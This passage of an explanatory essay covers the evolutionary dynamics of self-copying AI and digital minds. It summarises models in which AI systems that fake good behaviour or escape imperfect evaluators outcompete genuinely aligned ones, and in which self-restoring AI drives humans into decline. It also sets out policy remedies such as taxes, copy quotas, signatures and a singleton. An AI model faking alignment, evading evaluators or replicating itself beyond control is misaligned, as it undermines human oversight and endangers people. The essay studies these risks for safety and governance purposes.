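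Even if selection favours some alignment, humans may not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned behaviour helps the human population grow and self-directed behaviour harms it:

human growth rate = g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

Here g is growth without AI, b is the benefit of aligned behaviour, d is the harm from self-directed behaviour, and E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. If exposure can rise without limit, the aligned share must exceed d / (b + d). This threshold is one half if benefit and harm are equally strong, and one third if the benefit is twice as strong. In the earlier example, the aligned share is at most 20 per cent, which is too low in both cases.

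The outcome depends on whether AI systems can restore themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so failures reduce their numbers and people get a chance to recover. This part of Butler's argument holds up best. Complete dependence on people prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, even when it doesn't lead AI to treat people well.

If AI systems can restore themselves well enough to outgrow humans without any help, a decline in the human population reinforces itself. Fewer people can offer less help, which lowers the aligned share and speeds up the decline. Growth can also reinforce itself, since a larger population has more help to offer. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. The runs differed only in when failures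 happened. In one run where humans won, five failures in the first human generation held the AI population back while the human population grew. In a run where humans lost, there was only one failure, so in this model reliable AI can be worse for humans than AI that often breaks down.

### What remains after control ends

People can currently refuse to run systems that misbehave, so they don't have to rely on rewards. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces a system's replication. With perfect detection and no other complications, aligned systems win if the penalty reduces replication more than helping does.

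This changes when evaluators make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge one instance in ten, and that helping lowers an agent's payoff by 10 per cent, faking good behaviour by 15 per cent and escaping the evaluators by 20 per cent. Genuine compliance then wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Self-directed behaviour does better when the penalty is smaller. Fakers take over when it is larger, because honest systems lose too much from being misjudged, much as deceptive programs take over in Harris's model.

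Suppose the penalty is well chosen and nearly all AI systems are aligned when control ends. Selection then depends only on what people do. If they help AI systems at random, aligned systems still reproduce less because of their good behaviour and get no extra help in return. If good behaviour reduces reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 0.95^50, or 8 per cent, of its initial value.

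If people still direct their help accurately, the decline is much slower, which can be misleading. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87 per cent during the first human generation after control ended, but it was falling towards 48, 38 and 20 per cent and typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close. In the third case, the population would have looked safe for centuries while the aligned share fell towards 20 per cent, below the one third that humans needed to survive. Fakers, by contrast, would stop pretending as soon as the penalties ended.

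People might lose control of AI without anyone deciding to give it up. They can shut down an AI system only if they can manage without it, and keeping that ability can put them at a disadvantage. In a separate model, Lo and Zhao find that the share of people who stay independent settles at the chance of a serious AI failure in their generation divided by the fraction by which independence reduces reproduction. The share therefore falls as AI becomes more reliable. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent and independence reduces reproduction by 30 per cent, only one person in six stays independent.

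### How far to trust the thresholds

The insurance argument assumes that instances of one lineage behave independently, so that some help people while others don't, but copies of one model often behave alike. If they all do the same thing in a given generation, the lineage can't benefit from a mixture, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, full alignment then survives only if self-restoration is at most about 0.6 per cent of human help, down from about 20 per cent. Without self-restoration, the accuracy people need rises from 86 to over 99 per cent.

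Who restores a failed system also matters. In practice, the owner will usually restore it if it makes money, even if it harms other people. When a harmful system is restored this way, the help has, in the model's terms, gone to the wrong system. Many owners also use software that restarts failed programs automatically. If that software works without people, it counts as self-restoration, so some systems may already depend on people less than they seem to.

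Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has a record of shared failures from which to estimate p, and they assume, rather than show, that self-directed AI harms humans. Most of the results also assume that each AI population has already reached its best mixture, although their simulations show that this can take many human generations. Because they define alignment as behaviour, their model treats an AI system that cares about people the same as one that helps them for the reward.

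To test how much the result depends on the chosen values, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they thought plausible, with no self-restoration and no ordinary rewards. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. Making failures more frequent, helping less demanding, people more accurate and the required share lower all at once raised this to 99.7 per cent. When the only change was that people also gave aligned systems a reward worth 20 per cent of their normal output, the figure rose from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. These figures aren't probabilities, since the ranges are guesses.

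## Proposals to control copying and change what succeeds

In Lo and Zhao's model, steady rewards favour helpful AI systems, but somebody has to pay for those rewards, and rivals who don't pay save money. Bostrom saw only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, which stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. A society can stop their competitors from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents multiply at least as fast as their competitors. Other proposals limit copying itself.

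### Stopping unwanted types before they arise

Bostrom thinks prevention alone can't work because the unwanted types already exist. Some people alive today would surely upload themselves if they could, make many copies and give up leisure to multiply faster. These people would "somehow have to disappear from the population", and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

Prevention can delay a takeover by agents that multiply fast. Suppose a screening programme keeps out 999 of every 1,000 such agents, and the one that gets through multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than everybody else. The delay is about 690 generations, which is less than two years if agents produce a generation a day. Everyone who can create digital agents would have to take part, since one careless firm can create the lineage that takes over. The programme would also have to start before copying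 does, since after that it would mean deleting existing agents.

Bostrom still recommends prevention where it takes few resources, is ethically acceptable, and the harm is clear. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Taxes and subsidies

Governments can also change which agents succeed. Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing thought to unconscious modules, but calls it crude, because such modules do many tasks best. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Agents would then outsource only where they gained most from it, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

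Suppose every agent costs a dollar an hour to run, and some spend another cent an hour on music. A government then charges each agent without music a fifth of a cent an hour and divides the money among the agents that buy music.

| Music lovers' share of the population | Subsidy for each (cents an hour) | A music lover's total cost (cents an hour) | Any other agent's total cost (cents an hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
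| 10% | 1.8 | 99.2 | 100.2 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 100.2 | 100.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 100.8 | 100.2 |

Music lovers multiply faster than the rest while they are rare and more slowly once they are common, so their share settles at 20 per cent. Doubling the tax would raise it to 40 per cent.

Deciding who qualifies for the subsidy is the hard part, because an agent could claim it by playing music it doesn't enjoy. Harris advises rewarding objective performance to avoid this kind of deception, but nobody has an objective test for enjoyment or consciousness.

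Bostrom would restrain other kinds of agents only if they reduce the total room available to eudaemonic agents. Many would be harmless or useful, much as other species are to humans, so he doesn't want to tax them all out of existence.

An economist might object to government involvement because people who value eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves, and governments don't normally tax investment to make people enjoy their money sooner. Bostrom answers that property may not be safe from powerful competitors, that eudaemonic agents' values may change over time, and that people will leave it to others to pay for a future they all want. A tax solves the last problem by making everybody contribute. It helps much less with the other two, since agents powerful enough to corrupt a legislature could also get it to repeal the tax.

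A single government can introduce such a tax, even after copying has spread, provided the taxed agents don't yet control the government. But an agent that moves abroad cuts its costs from 100.2 cents to 100. When pay is close to running cost, that saving is enough to drive the agents still paying the tax out of business.

Fines have a similar weakness. Markovic (December 2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reported two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. If a court bankrupts one company while its clone carries on with the same software and practices, the lineage loses very little, so the penalty would have to apply to the clones too.

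### Deposits, quotas and shared votes

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests judging whether limits on copying would oppress digital minds with the same moral status as humans by asking what limits people would accept for themselves. If anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, some people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Governments would probably require parents to deposit enough money for each child's needs, or hand out permits under a quota. If such rules would be fair to humans with that ability, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

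Requiring a deposit from anyone who makes a copy would protect taxpayers but hardly protect wages. Suppose the deposit is a year's running costs, or $8,760 at a dollar an hour, and earns no interest. If lenders could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, tying up the money costs them five cents an hour, so copying continues until pay falls to about $1.05 an hour. A quota can hold pay at any level, but the higher it holds pay, the more people gain by cheating. At five dollars an hour, an illegal copy earns its owner four dollars an hour after running costs.

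Without limits on copying, a guaranteed income would fail to support humans even if the government never ran out of money. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal payment would have to shrink towards what a digital mind needs, which is too little to keep a human alive. If the government instead gave money to whoever benefited most, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

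Copying could also distort elections. A single emulation whose copies doubled every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days, if it had the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. If somebody made 999 copies, the original and the copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. This removes the political motive for copying, but copies that later disagree would each have almost no say. The rule also doesn't settle whether an AI system that isn't a copy of any voter should have a vote. A country would need to adopt the rule before copies held a majority, because afterwards they would have to vote away their own power.

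Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well if humans kept as little as 0.01 per cent of all resources. Somebody who wanted only to maximise total well-being would lose almost nothing. Humans might find the result at least 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The difficulty is stopping the digital minds from taking the humans' share later. One approach is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold this arrangement and design successors that want the same.

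Many people would object to choosing a child's loyalties by genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there is no natural default, and might be able to avoid the inner conflict an engineered human could suffer. But if loyalty to humans puts a mind at any disadvantage, minds with slightly less of it will multiply faster, as happens in Lo and Zhao's model after human control ends. The agreement would therefore need limits on copying as well as loyal minds.

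Those limits need the consent of every country with enough computers to run many emulations. A single defector with enough spare computers can turn one stolen emulation into about a million in 20 days if the number of copies doubles daily.

### Central control of AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want to restrict the replication of AI systems, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their advice, human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete".

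*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving machines, proposed something similar for robots. They would reproduce only in special centres, where people could count them, limit how many were made each day, test each one before release, and stop all reproduction with a kill switch. The factory that makes the robots' bodies is an obvious place to exercise control, but a program needs only a computer to be copied, so the nearest equivalent is control over chips.

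Rana and Singh propose more specific rules for powerful agents. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. A data centre could then refuse to run unsigned agents and shut down all copies of a variant with a revoked signature. These agents could still run in any data centre that didn't check signatures.

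Complete control over copying is already impossible for models whose weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can make copies offline. Governments can still restrict the large computers that such models run on, but this may not work for long. In October, the Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that models may soon not need those computers to copy themselves. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate, although they struggled to complete the entire process.

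Müller and colleagues defend early action in their reply to Boudry by appealing to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. They compare the present to the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew the routes by which such a disease could reach humans, and governments could have regulated those routes more strictly.

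The principle applies to "cost-effective" measures, so it supports lineage records, which are fairly cheap, even if the danger is remote. Absolute control would mean monitoring computers all over the world and probably ending the publication of weights, which would be hard to justify as cost-effective if Boudry is right that feral AI is far off.

### Current rules on self-copying

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't itself forbid anything. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Rana and Singh argue that the Act and the main US framework for managing AI risk don't by themselves identify the point at which an AI system becomes a population of agents that change and compete.

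American states have concentrated on making developers disclose their plans, and their laws fall far short of central control of reproduction. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety plans and reports of threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits, a first for a US state, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

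Several federal proposals go further, but none is law. A Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki would have the government test advanced AI and report on dangers that include "self-replication capabilities". According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill to license frontier models, regulate advanced chips and set up controls against models escaping from laboratories. Until federal safeguards exist, the bill would also ban models that improve themselves or change their own shutdown controls.

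*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new regulator has set rules. It would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, existing models already have such traits. The objection shows that a ban on capabilities can come after models already have them. A rule about conduct, such as Rana and Singh's ban on agents obtaining their own servers, could take effect without outlawing the models people already use.

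### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would work

All these remedies can fail if one country refuses to adopt them. Bostrom argues that a country could control evolution within its borders, but selection would then act on countries. Countries that spent nothing on eudaemonic agents would grow faster, and the others would become less important or give up their policies.

Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its surplus on eudaemonic agents while its rival reinvests everything. The country's economy halves relative to its rival's with every ten doublings of the rival's economy. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, each halving takes more than two centuries. If economies doubled every month, as Hanson guessed for emulations, it would take ten months.

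Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. Because no outside competitor could displace it, a singleton can adopt policies that reduce output. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and included ways of enforcing itself. Shulman suggested that superorganisms could enforce an alliance of great powers. Bostrom adds that a singleton could interfere very little in people's lives and permit experiments, since it could still step in if one turned out badly.

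A singleton might also emerge from a war. If agents could bind themselves permanently to a coalition, the winning coalition would be a singleton, but the world would have spent resources on weapons and lost lives and trade. This route also requires that nobody use a weapon that kills everyone. Bostrom would rather reach the same result by agreement.

Such an agreement would need the consent of every power that could otherwise outgrow the rest. It could come after copying had spread, although eudaemonic agents would by then have less bargaining power. But it would have to be in place before anyone launched probes at nearly the speed of light, because nobody could catch them. Bostrom suggests postponing space settlement until every colonist can be built to want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. Safety checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that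 the chance of defection fell towards zero.

Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. In September 2026 a group of heads of state called for an international institution to govern AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He also urged countries to invest in technology for verifying how AI hardware is used. A deal between China and the United States would need this kind of technology, because each would want proof that the other wasn't secretly running more systems than agreed.

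### A bad regime could last forever

Bostrom admits that a singleton increases the risk of an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. A stable singleton must have no outside competitors and prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, so nobody could overthrow it if it were tyrannical.

Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends partly on what competition would destroy. Suppose eudaemonic agents own half of everything and the economy can double 70 times before it runs out of resources. A good singleton would preserve their half, and an oppressive one would leave them nothing.

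| Share of surplus that eudaemonic agents spend on their values | Their final share without a singleton | Chance of oppression at which a singleton stops being worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 49% | 2% |
| 1% | 38% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 98% |

The case for a singleton is therefore weak if what people value takes few resources, or if agents can postpone it, as Christiano suggested. The case is stronger if rivals would seize eudaemonic agents' property, a possibility the table excludes. If permanent oppression would be worse than extinction, the acceptable risk is lower in every row.

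A singleton could also be well-meaning and wrong. Hanson's worry about cultural drift rests on the idea that societies improve mostly when some cultures thrive and others fail. A world with a single highest authority might allow many cultures, but it would have no rival whose success could show that its own constitution was a mistake.

### Hanson's alternative

Hanson would rely on property, contracts and trade. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argued that even if sharing values brings more benefits than he thinks, this implies only that groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one group should cover the world. He also expected that making minds more loyal would make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile. But he was writing about superorganisms, and Bostrom's singleton doesn't need shared values, only a way to enforce some common laws.

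Contracts also depend on courts to hold emulations to their agreements and protect their property. A defector in a country without such courts can steal copies and put them to work. Courts that reached every country would come close to the minimal singleton that Bostrom describes.

Hanson and Bostrom still disagree about what those courts should protect. Hanson would let competition change what digital minds value, as long as the courts protected their property and contracts. Bostrom would tax the winners to keep eudaemonic agents in existence. Under Hanson's rules, those agents would have to live on what they earned or already owned, so they would need to acquire property before cheap copying drove their pay down to the cost of running them.
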